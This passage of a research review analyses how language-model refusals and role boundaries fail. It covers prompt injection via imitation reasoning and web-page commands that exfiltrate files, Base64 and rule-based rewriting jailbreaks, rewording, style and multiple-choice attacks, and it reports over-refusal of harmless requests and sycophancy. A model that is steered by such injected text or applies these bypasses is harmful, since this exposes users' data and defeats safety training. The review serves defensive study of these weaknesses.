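| Repeating the label and using a probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.4% |

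For the methods that check a response, the last column shows how often the check raises an alarm. The 14 percent in the first row are Gemma's own refusals, which a check would not prevent. The column therefore doesn't show that repeating the label makes Gemma refuse fewer safe requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested the probe on Llama, Qwen, Gemma, gpt-oss and other open models. The probe detected nearly all harmful responses with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. It also worked on a DeepSeek reasoning model that often continued its harmful response after the label alone. On Gemma, jailbreaks that changed only the prompt succeeded more than half the time on average without protection, and 2 percent of the time with the probe.

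The researchers also varied the tokens they added. The word "assistant" usually gave the clearest signal. Any special token from the label worked much better than a line break, so the label does more than interrupt the text. Probes on the label were also consistently more accurate than probes on the last token of the response.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that safety training has concentrated information about harm in the label. A simpler explanation for the renewed refusals is that the label marks the start of a turn, where training has made refusals most likely, so adding it gives the model another chance to begin with a refusal. The two explanations are compatible: the probe results suggest that the label's activations collect information about the harmful text, and the start of a turn may make that information more likely to lead to a refusal.

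The probe adds little time or memory use because the model can reuse calculations it has already made for the conversation. On models with 8 billion parameters, each check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory. A separate safety judge needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check a response of 10,000 tokens. Any-Depth Alignment can still let some harmful tokens reach the user before a check stops the response. It works only while the operator keeps it switched on, and the probe needs access to the model's activations.

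### Tags, style and the apparent speaker

An assistant that can browse the web receives text from several sources in the same stream of tokens. A web page might contain a command addressed to the assistant, and following it could expose the user's files. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a model treats text from a source with little authority as if it came from one with more. Role tags are supposed to prevent this by marking which text came from the user and which came from a tool, such as a web browser.

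Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether tags determine how a model represents the source of a passage. They trained a probe on passages of non-conversational web text, each placed inside five different sets of tags that marked it as system text, a user's message, the model's thinking, the assistant's answer or the output of a tool. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only how the tags changed the activations. A probe trained on ordinary conversations could not have isolated the effect of the tags, because text in user tags also tends to sound like a user.

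For each token, the probe gives P(role | h), the probability of each role given the token's activations h. In a conversation about gardening, the probability of the thinking role averaged 85 percent across the tokens of gpt-oss-20b's thinking. It averaged 83 percent when the researchers removed all the tags. When they put the entire conversation inside user tags, it averaged 85 percent, and the user role received only 2 percent.

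A larger test, with 200 real conversations and four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, also found that writing style had more influence than the tag when the two conflicted. The researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, as if they had come from a web page. The probe still gave the user role an average probability of 76 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and never gave the tool role more than 20 percent.

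Ye and colleagues go further and say that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal representation, but their results suggest a weaker conclusion. The probe could distinguish the tags when the text was neutral, so the tags affect the activations. The probe's five probabilities also have to add up to 100 percent, so a strong signal for one role lowers the others, even if the activations still contain information about the real tag in a direction that the probe does not use.

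The researchers then tested whether this confusion affects safety. They took harmful requests and added text that imitated a model's private reasoning and argued for answering. Six OpenAI models had attack success rates of 0 to 4 percent on the original StrongREJECT requests. With the imitation reasoning, the rates exceeded 80 percent for the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17 to 52 percent for three GPT-5 models.

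The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, had an average success rate of 60 percent, compared with 63 percent for plausible ones. When another model reworded the text to remove the reasoning style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. Without the misleading style, the tag had more influence. The probe's average probability for the thinking role fell from 79 to 29 percent, and its average probability for the user role, the correct one, rose to 63 percent.

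The probe could also predict which attempts would succeed before the model wrote anything. The researchers grouped 626 attempts by how strongly the probe assigned the imitation reasoning to the thinking role. The success rate was 9 percent in the lowest group and 90 percent in the highest. Some of this predictive power comes from including both the original and the reworded versions, which already had very different success rates.

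A second experiment avoids most of this problem. An assistant had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, including false statements about who had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the command's success rate rose from 2 percent when the probe gave it the lowest probabilities of being user text to 70 percent when the probe gave it the highest. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the role stated in the surrounding text.

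This is good evidence that the role signal predicts failure, but it doesn't fully establish that the signal causes it. The surrounding text could raise the user probability and separately make the command more persuasive. Changing the role signal without changing any text would be a stronger test.

### Delimiters around untrusted text

Developers often put a document or web page between delimiters, such as tags, and tell the model to treat everything inside as information, not instructions. Ye and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on this for security. The models had extensive training with their own role tags, yet the style of the text still influenced them more than the tags did. Delimiters invented for one application are unlikely to have a stronger effect. They are also usually ordinary characters, so an attacker could type the closing delimiter and make the rest of the text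 appear to be outside the delimited section.

Repeating a tag in a long document may not help either. Ye and colleagues found that the probability of the system role fell steadily as text moved further from the start of the prompt, and inserting more system tags did not change this. They tested only the system role, so tags for other roles might behave differently.

Existing models resist many simple injections. In another test with a private file, a fake user command on a web page succeeded in at most 2 percent of attempts against every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 percent. Adding imitation reasoning to the command raised the success rate to between 56 and 70 percent across the models.

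The low rates for simple commands therefore do not show that the tags established a secure boundary. Ye and colleagues think models have mainly learned to recognise familiar attacks. They cite tests by other researchers in which people who kept adjusting their attacks succeeded close to 100 percent of the time, even against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. Those rates are much higher than one would expect from ordinary web pages, but a security measure has to work against determined attackers too.

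Some proposed defences give the model more information about where a text comes from. One marks the source throughout the passage instead of only at its edges. Another adds the source to each token's numerical representation before the first layer. Developers can also train models to ignore instructions in passages marked as data. Ye and colleagues suggest using their probes to check whether such methods change how a model represents roles or only teach it to recognise more attacks.

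The rewording experiment suggests another possible defence, which is to rewrite untrusted text in a neutral style before the assistant reads it. This would make it harder for an attacker to imitate the model's reasoning, but a command could survive the rewriting. The rewriting could also remove details that the user needs.

Delimiters remain useful for marking where a document begins and ends when nobody is trying to deceive the model, but restrictions outside the model are safer when the text could be hostile. In the experiments with the private file, the assistant could both read the file and send it to another computer. If the software had blocked either action, the command could not have exposed the file, whatever role the model assigned to the command.

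### Why tags can affect refusal without identifying the speaker

In their work on refusal, Leong and colleagues studied the tokens between a message and its response, which collect information from the message. In their work on speaker roles, Ye and colleagues studied how tags affect the activations of the words inside them. These are different effects of the template, because a token can carry a summary of a passage without controlling how the model interprets every word in it.

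The position of a tag probably also matters. In Any-Depth Alignment, the assistant label comes immediately before the model writes, when the new turn has no words whose style could conflict with it. A tag around a web page competes with the style of the whole page. The same kind of token may therefore strongly affect the next few words but have little effect on how the model represents a long passage.

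Misleading text in the user's message could weaken a refusal even when every part of the chat template is correct. If a passage resembles the model's own reasoning that the request is acceptable, the template tokens after it may encode that conclusion and a weaker refusal signal.

This last step is an inference, and the two lines of research used different models. Leong and colleagues studied chat models with at most 9 billion parameters, while Ye and colleagues measured roles in larger and newer ones. Researchers could test the connection by measuring both signals in the same model during the same attacks, then changing the role signal in the message and checking whether the refusal signal at the template tokens also changes.

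## Whether safety training carries over to other surface forms

The template tokens around a user's message are the same in every conversation, but the message itself can take almost any form. People write in many languages, in verse, in code and in abbreviations, and safety training can include examples of only some of these forms. A model will refuse a harmful request written in another form only if what it learned from those examples carries over.

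### The mismatched-generalisation argument

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that it often does not carry over. They call the problem mismatched generalisation. Their argument has three premises:

1. A model learns to read and carry out requests from pretraining and instruction data, which cover an enormous range of text.
2. It learns to refuse from safety training, which uses far fewer and less varied examples.
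3. The ability to carry out requests extends to some forms of text to which the habit of refusing does not.

It follows that a model will fail to refuse some harmful requests it understands, only because of how they are written. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third needs evidence, because a model could learn from plain English examples to refuse harmful requests in every form it can read. Developers had already reported that safety training carried over between languages.

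The argument predicts that a model will refuse harmful requests in forms its safety training covered, often comply in forms it can read but was not trained to refuse in, and give no harmful help in forms it cannot read. Wei and colleagues tested this with 32 harmful requests and Base64, a standard code that writes data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 3 percent of the requests in plain English and to 34 percent when both the request and the response were in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to only 3 percent of the Base64 requests, because it could not read them. About 91 percent of its responses to them were too confused or off-topic to classify.

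In this case, the more capable model was less safe. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because safety training has to cover each new form of text a model learns to read. They also argued that safety measures need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that cannot decode Base64 will not detect a harmful request written in it.

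The evidence for the third premise was weaker than these figures suggest. The 34 percent came from changing the form of the response as well as the request. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 3 of 32 requests (9 percent), and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 gave none. Wei and colleagues had no access to either model's training data, so they could not check which forms it covered, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called mismatched generalisation part of a "prominent hypothesis".

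### Requests rewritten by a fixed rule

A stricter test needs a form of text that safety training cannot have covered, and a check that the model can read it. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, made such a form by rewriting text with a fixed rule. The rule is reversible, so it loses no information, and the result does not resemble any natural language. They then measured two things in plain and rewritten text, how well a model does ordinary tasks and how often it gives harmful responses:

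Uₒ = mean of U(Π(f(x))), Uₜ = mean of U(Π(f(T(x))))

Aₒ = mean of A(Π(f(x))), Aₜ = mean of A(Π(f(T(x))))

Here x is a prompt, T(x) is the rewritten prompt and f gives the model's response. Π turns a rewritten response back into English so that both forms can be scored the same way. U is 1 for a correct answer to a benchmark question, A is 1 for a harmful response to a harmful request, and each is otherwise 0. The subscripts stand for original and transformed.

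Li and colleagues compare the change in benchmark score, Uₜ − Uₒ, with the change in attack success rate, Aₜ − Aₒ, because the scores and rates themselves are not on the same scale. If refusals carried over as well as abilities, a model that kept its benchmark scores in the rewritten form would also keep its low rate of harmful responses. They used 100 questions each from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K, and 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. They counted a response as harmful only if two safety judges both rated its harmfulness at least 3 out of 5.

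| Model | Harmful responses, plain text | Harmful responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.3% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 12.0% |

Most of the models kept much of their ability in the rewritten form. GPT-4.1 mini scored 9.7 points lower on MMLU, but 1 point higher on ARC-Challenge and 5 higher on GSM8K. Gemini's scores changed by at most 7.3 points. But Qwen's score on GSM8K fell from 75.0 to 4.7 percent, though it still gave harmful responses to two thirds of the harmful requests. Mistral's rate of harmful responses hardly changed because it already answered most harmful requests in plain English.

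These figures overstate how badly safety training carries over, because the models were being taught to comply with harmful requests in the rewritten form while they were learning to read it. At first they could not read it. GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on all three benchmarks and gave no harmful responses, as expected from the argument about unreadable text. Li and colleagues therefore taught the form to GPT-4.1 mini and the open models by fine-tuning, and to Gemini and Claude by putting examples in the prompt. In both cases, a tenth of the examples were harmful requests with harmful responses.

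Fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour in plain English. GPT-4.1 mini no longer refused or safely answered every harmful request, as it had before fine-tuning, and Llama's score on ARC-Challenge fell from 84.3 to 57.3 percent. In some of the table's comparisons, fine-tuning had therefore made the model worse in both conditions.

### Training with only harmless examples

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama again, this time without harmful examples. The model then gave harmful responses to 1.7 percent of requests in plain English and 40.3 percent in the rewritten form. Its benchmark scores differed by no more than 3 points between the two forms. Adding harmful examples progressively raised the rate in the rewritten form, to 79.7 percent when they made up a fifth of the training data, while the rate in plain English rose only to 5.3 percent. Harmful examples therefore explain some of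 the effect, but Llama's rate without them was still more than half of the 67.7 percent in the main experiment.

The 40.3 percent figure also understates how much refusals declined. In one run, Llama complied with 41 percent of the harmful requests and clearly refused only 10 percent. The other responses neither complied nor clearly refused, although they were properly written in the new form.

This experiment creates the mismatch it is meant to detect, because every example in the rewritten form showed the model answering and none showed it refusing. According to the first two premises, ordinary training leaves the same kind of mismatch. The result shows that such a mismatch leads to unsafe compliance when it exists, but not how often ordinary training leaves one.

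The most informative experiment added examples of refusals to the training data. With examples in plain English, Llama still gave harmful responses to 38.3 percent of the rewritten requests, about as many as before. With the same examples in the rewritten form, the rate fell to 8.3 percent, and benchmark scores did not fall. A general loss of caution during fine-tuning cannot explain this difference. Llama could refuse requests and could interpret the rewritten form, but it needed training on refusals in that form.

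In the harmless-only condition, Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Llama and Gemma to restate each request in plain English before answering it. Llama's rate of harmful responses to rewritten requests fell from 40.3 to 14.3 percent. Gemma's fell from 49.3 to 20.7 percent, close to its 17.7 percent rate for requests in plain English. This suggests that the models' refusals depended on the request appearing in a familiar form, and that understanding the request was not enough to trigger them.

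Harmful requests are open-ended, while the benchmark questions have short, definite answers, so a change of form might affect them differently. To rule this out, Li and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each of the 100 harmful requests. For example, a request for an article about trafficking endangered species became one for an article about protecting them. The four models fulfilled between 85.3 and 99.0 percent of the harmless requests in plain English, and the rewritten form lowered this by at most 4.4 points, while it raised their rates of harmful responses by 51 to 64 points. However, the models' training had included harmful examples, which again accounts for part of the difference.

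If the argument is right, harmful responses should also disappear when the text becomes unreadable. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewritten text. As they deleted or replaced more characters, Llama's benchmark scores and its rate of harmful responses both fell to almost zero. When they inserted characters, the scores also fell to almost zero, but the model still gave harmful responses to 36 percent of the requests at the highest level of errors. This may be because a few recognisable words are enough to start answering an open-ended request, whereas answering a multiple-choice question requires the details.

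Newer commercial models differ greatly. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.3 Instant the same kind of examples they had shown Gemini and Claude, and it gave harmful responses to only about 1 percent of the rewritten requests. It refused 70 percent in ordinary English and another 26 percent in the rewritten form. A more capable model therefore need not have a wider safety gap. The experiment cannot establish whether this result comes from the model's training, its reasoning about the request or separate filters run by OpenAI.

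### Five versions of the same request

The rewritten text in these experiments is unlike anything ordinary users send. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, tested more natural changes on models that had received no special training. They took 370 harmful requests from public benchmarks and made four new versions of each: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Every model received the same text, so its skill at translating or paraphrasing could not affect the result. A safety judge then decided whether each response gave usable harmful help.

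The table gives the rate of unsafe compliance for each version. The last column counts a request if at least one of its five versions got a harmful response.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% | 12.4% |
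| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% | 25.1% |

No version was consistently the most dangerous. Averaged over the five models, the rates ranged from 7.9 percent for indirect questions to 12.5 percent for Chinese, compared with 12.4 percent for the original requests. Of the 20 comparisons between a new version and the original, six were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Five were decreases, and the one increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese. The outcome often changed for only a few requests, so the tests may have missed some real differences.

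The average rates were stable across versions, but the results for many individual requests changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful responses to 14.9 percent of the 370 original requests, and no other version had a higher rate. However, 27.8 percent of the requests got a harmful response in at least one of the five versions, so 48 requests that got a safe response in the original version got a harmful one in another.

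Trying anything five times gives more chances of a failure, so some increase is to be expected. If each version of a request succeeded or failed independently of the others, the share with at least one harmful response would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

where p₁ to p₅ are the rates for the five versions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this is 1 − 0.851 × 0.857 × 0.922 × 0.935 × 0.927, or about 42 percent. The actual figure is roughly halfway between 14.9 and 42 percent. Some requests are thus more likely than others to succeed in any version, but which version a person happens to use also matters.

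Random variation in the responses could produce the same pattern, so Zhou and colleagues measured this "noise floor" by sending the original version of each request five times. For both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, none of the 370 requests went from a safe response to an unsafe one, even though 98 percent of DeepSeek's repeated responses differed in wording. The new versions drew unsafe responses to another 9.2 percent of the requests from GPT-4o-mini and 6.2 percent from DeepSeek.

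Zhou and colleagues did not measure the noise floor for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest effect, so its 27.8 percent could include some random variation. The noise check also used only the original English version, so it would miss errors the judge makes on particular forms, such as mixed English and Chinese. However, a human annotator labelled 185 of the responses and agreed closely with the judge in both languages, so such errors probably don't explain most of the effect.

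According to the judge, about 92 to 94 percent of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions preserved the original meaning, but only 82.4 percent of the indirect questions did. Leaving out the versions that changed the meaning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure for any of the five only slightly, from 27.8 to 25.9 percent.

In the same data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe compliance fell from 14.9 to 7.8 percent when the requests were in Chinese, although its refusal rate also fell, from 71.4 to 58.6 percent. Counting only refusals would have wrongly suggested a loss of safety, because many responses neither refused nor gave usable harmful help. Zhou and colleagues stopped every response after 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before they became harmful.

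### Average risk and the risk from repeated attempts

The average rate, which rewording hardly changed, is roughly the risk when someone sends a single version of a request. The rate for any of the five versions is higher and applies to an attacker who can try them all. Like the format spread for benchmark scores, it can only stay the same or rise as researchers add more versions. It also leaves out the requests that a new version made safer.

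Safety tests that use only one version of each request will miss many of the failures that an attacker could find. On average, testing a single version revealed 53 percent of the requests that succeeded in at least one of the five versions, and testing three revealed 85 percent. These percentages apply only to this set of versions, three of which came from the same translation software. Testing more varied versions would probably reveal more failures, so each single version would account for a smaller share of them.

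In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, polite and threatening. On 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the average attack success rate across 16 models rose from 10.4 percent for the original wording to 36.1 percent for the natural-sounding rewrites. Yet no single tone averaged above 13.8 percent, and several averaged below 5 percent. The 36.1 percent therefore seems to include every request for which at least one of the eleven tones worked. Curious, fearful and compassionate wording did somewhat better than the original, but most of the reported rise comes from making eleven attempts instead of one.

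### Harmless requests change too

If rewording sometimes makes a model answer a harmful request, it might also make the model refuse a harmless one. Zhou and colleagues tested this by making the same changes to the 250 safe requests from XSTest. The table shows how many requests of each kind got an appropriate response in their original form but an inappropriate one in at least one changed version.

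| Model | Harmful requests that became unsafe | Harmless requests that the model began to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.4% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.2% | 18.0% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the decision to answer or refuse changed more often on harmless requests than on harmful ones. Some requests seem to lie close to the point where these models start to refuse, so a change of wording can switch the decision either way. If the models were only losing their safety training, they would refuse less of everything. XSTest makes this more likely because its safe requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so many of them must lie near that point. The harmful requests were not chosen this way, so comparing the two columns does not fairly show which kind of error is more common.

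### Requests for a particular style

Rewording a request might also consistently make a model more likely to answer it, if the new wording is typical of harmless requests. Instruction-tuning data contain many requests for lists, summaries and poems, and nearly all of them are harmless. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) examined whether models learn to treat such wording as a sign that a request is safe to answer.

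Researchers took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed the words that asked for a particular kind of response. For example, a request for a list of chemical weapons became the name of the topic. Of 36 models, 32 had a higher attack success rate with the full request than with the shortened one. The increase was not significantly related to a model's size or release date.

The full and shortened requests do not always mean the same thing. A short definition is a reasonable response to the name of a topic, but not to a request for a list. In another case, removing the style turned a request to write a harmful program into only a phrase describing what the program would do. A model is less likely to produce harmful detail when the request does not say what to produce, so some of the difference must come from the request becoming vaguer. The count of 32 models also does not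 show how large the increases were.

Xiao and colleagues report two findings that link the effect to what models learned from their training data. Models that paid more attention to the style words relative to the harmful topic tended to have larger increases, with a rank correlation of 0.456, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, the style words that made a request succeed also appeared more often in that data. Neither finding establishes a cause, but the researchers then experimented with changing the training data.

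Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples that all asked for the same style, either lists or poems, raised the attack success rate for every kind of harmful request, most sharply for requests in the training style. Mixing in more examples without a style reduced the rise. With 10,000 examples, the increase in the matching style was 28 points for lists and 39 points for poems. Vaguer requests can't explain these increases, because the harmful requests stayed the same and only the training changed.

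This agrees with Li and colleagues' results from training on rewritten text. Training a model on only harmless requests in a particular form makes it more likely to answer harmful requests in that form. In both cases, including a modest number of refusals of requests in the same form prevented most of this effect, and Xiao and colleagues base their proposed defence on this finding. The list and poem experiments are closer to ordinary use, since companies often fine-tune a model for a single task with requests in a uniform style.

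### Sentence patterns and refusal

Models may also learn to associate a topic with the grammar of the sentences it usually appears in. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are common sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a name. In its opening example, a model answers "France" when asked where Paris is located. The model gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but makes no sense.

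Researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, always using the same sentence pattern for a given type of fact. The model with 13 billion parameters then completed 94 percent of the facts correctly, and still completed 93 percent when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. Accuracy fell to 40 percent when they used a pattern that belonged to another type of fact. A model can therefore come to rely on the sentence pattern and neglect the meaning, at least when the training data tie patterns to types of fact this strictly. The pattern alone was not enough, however, since accuracy was only 13 percent when the researchers filled it with random words of the right parts of speech.

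Shaib and colleagues then tested refusals in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct with 1,000 harmful requests. They placed a standard instruction before or after each request. The instruction came from a set of training exercises in either step-by-step reasoning or mathematics. They also tried four altered versions of each instruction. Without an added instruction, the model refused 40 percent of the requests.

| Version of the added instruction | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
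|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Opposite meanings | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The fall from 40 to 2.5 percent is the paper's most striking safety result, but it is not typical. The reasoning instruction reduced refusals in nine of ten cases, while the mathematics instruction increased them in eight of ten. If unfamiliar additions disabled safety training, refusals should have fallen with both instructions.

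The results also give little evidence that grammar is responsible. The first four versions of each instruction have the same sequence of parts of speech, but when the reasoning instruction is placed before the request, their refusal rates range from 2.5 to 35.7 percent. The version with synonyms has a refusal rate close to that of the paraphrase, which has different grammar, and both are close to the 40 percent rate without any added instruction. The exact words evidently matter more than the grammar. They appear repeatedly in a set of training exercises that contains no refusals, so the model may have learned that these words always lead to an answer.

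The additions also change the task. A model that follows the added instruction may produce a reasoning exercise about the request instead of the harmful help. Shaib and colleagues counted refusals in this test, not harmful responses, so the fall in the refusal rate to 2.5 percent does not show that the model gave usable help with the requests it did not refuse. They give separate examples in which a bypassed refusal led to harmful content.

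### A safety failure or general instability

The studies seem to disagree about whether changes of form weaken safety in particular. Li and colleagues found that unsafe compliance rose sharply while responses to harmless requests barely changed. Zhou and colleagues found that responses to both harmful and harmless requests changed, though average rates hardly moved.

The most likely reason is that safety training covers some forms better than others. Chinese and paraphrased English are ordinary ways of writing, and the developers of large commercial models have probably included both in safety training. Refusals then usually carry over, and responses change only for requests on the borderline between refusal and compliance. Safety training doesn't cover artificial rewritings, so refusals can fail for all kinds of harmful requests. Nobody outside the companies can check what the safety data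 contained, but Li and colleagues' experiment with refusal examples supports this explanation because it changed the coverage directly.

Mismatched generalisation therefore explains failures that go mostly from refusal to compliance and that disappear when the model is trained to refuse requests in the same form. It does not explain why a model refuses a paraphrase of a harmless request it had answered before. An unstable decision about whether to refuse explains that better, and it resembles the way a new format can make some right benchmark answers wrong and some wrong ones right.

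The problem extends beyond refusals. Li and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion instead of giving the better-supported answer. Gemini 3 Flash's sycophancy rose from 52.0 to 68.7 percent when the questions were in the rewritten form. They also asked questions about two people that the text gave too little information to answer. Gemini chose the answer that fitted a social stereotype in 2.0 percent of the plain questions and 15.7 percent of the rewritten ones. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini showed similar increases on both tests.

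Developers try to instil all these habits after pretraining, which suggests that this kind of training may carry over less well than basic abilities do. But both models had been given harmful examples in the rewritten form, which might have weakened other good habits too. A model might also guess more often when text is harder for it to process, which would increase the number of stereotyped answers without any change in the model's values.

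### What larger changes can say about whitespace

None of these experiments changed only the whitespace. An extra space in a user's message leaves every word recognisable, so a model needs no special ability to read it. Safety training on ordinary text should therefore still apply, and mismatched generalisation gives little reason to expect models to refuse much less often.

Vicuna's safety training may not have carried over fully to responses that begin with a space. The model could continue fluently after the space, but it refused reliably only once Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned it on responses that began with one. Li and colleagues saw a similar recovery with refusal examples in the rewritten form, but that form was a whole way of writing rather than a single token in a particular position.

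The findings about style are weak evidence about the effects of whitespace. Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect they found to the meaning of the style request rather than to particular tokens, and placing the style words before or after the topic made little difference. The effect of adding a space to Vicuna's template depended on the token and its position, so a model could easily be sensitive to one kind of change and not the other.

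Zhou and colleagues' method could be applied to whitespace more readily than their results can. Researchers could send several hundred harmful requests, each paired with a closely matched harmless one, in a handful of whitespace variants, and repeat one variant to measure the noise. If whitespace changes led the model to refuse harmless requests about as often as they led it to answer harmful ones unsafely, the cause would probably be general instability. If mainly the responses to harmful requests changed, and refusal examples with the same spacing corrected this, mismatched generalisation would be the better explanation. The number of requests matters because the effects could be small. Even if none of 370 repeated requests produced a changed result, the true noise rate could be as high as 1 percent, and a study of that size could not reliably distinguish a smaller whitespace effect from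 chance.

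## Answer formats that leave little room to refuse

The answer format a developer requires can change whether a model refuses the same request. A chat response has room for a refusal, but a single letter, a pair of coordinates or a command to another program has no obvious place for one. Developers need these formats because software often reads the output.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

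A developer can simply ask for a format in the prompt. Every token remains available, so the model can still ignore the format and write a refusal. The developer can also enforce the format with constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) describe this with a formula equivalent to

p′(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) × v(x)

where c is the text so far, p(x | c) is the model's ordinary probability for the next token x, and v(x) is 1 if the format allows x and 0 if it does not. The remaining probabilities are then scaled up until they add up to 1.

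Suppose the format allows only the letters A to D, and the model gives "I", the start of a refusal, a probability of 0.96 and each letter 0.01. Enforcing the format rules out "I" and raises each letter's probability to 0.25. The model then outputs one of the letters, and nothing in the output shows that it was about to refuse.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer enforced JSON output, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). The developer supplies a schema listing the permitted fields and values, and the provider turns it into rules about which tokens the model may produce next. A schema can allow a refusal, for example through a status that means "rejected", so enforced JSON rules out refusal only when the schema has no such option.

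The studies of multiple-choice questions and coordinates described below requested an answer format but did not enforce it, so the models could still refuse in words, and sometimes did.

### Multiple-choice questions with only harmful options

In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 harmful questions in both Chinese and English, each with four harmful answer options. They put every question to 14 models in seven formats, from an open question to a demand that the model choose an option and explain why. Later formats also asked for a procedure.

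A response counted as a successful attack if it chose or justified a harmful option and contained more than the option's letter. Because choosing an option may add little to what is already in the prompt, Chen and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which required concrete steps or other information that makes the harm easier to carry out. On this measure, the average attack success rate rose from about 5 percent for open questions to 53.4 percent in Chinese and 51.7 percent in English when models had to choose and explain.

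Most of the effect seems to depend on the harmful options. In Chinese, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 31.0 percent of the time when it had to choose an option and explain, 30.0 percent when it only had to choose, and 8.7 percent when the options were removed. Replacing the harmful options with harmless ones cut the stricter success rate for four models from between 26.7 and 71.0 percent to at most 2 percent. The models still usually chose an option, so a question is much safer when it can be completed harmlessly. Some of the concrete detail in the harmful responses may also have come from the options.

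Asking for more harmful detail often lowered the attack success rate. When the prompt also demanded a procedure, the rate in Chinese fell from 65.7 to 20.3 percent for Qwen3-Max and from 78.0 to 6.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Such a prompt probably looks more like the requests that safety training teaches models to refuse.

Chen and colleagues then added a fifth option, which was to refuse. The table gives attack success rates in English.

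| Model | Four harmful options | With an option to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

Models could already refuse in their own words, but the fifth option let them refuse while still completing the task. That was enough for five of the six models. Llama, the exception, chose the option only 2.0 percent of the time and refused in its own words 33.3 percent of the time.

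A safety preamble in the system text reduced GPT-4o's rate from 34.3 to 1.3 percent without adding an option to refuse. At least for this model, a reminder can therefore be as effective as such an option.

Models that did well on the human-written questions often failed on questions written by other models. In Chinese, the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 5.7 to 99.7 percent on questions written by GPT-5. These questions may be less plainly harmful, and Chen and colleagues did not apply the stricter measure to them, so it is unclear how much usable help the responses gave.

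### Coordinates instead of words

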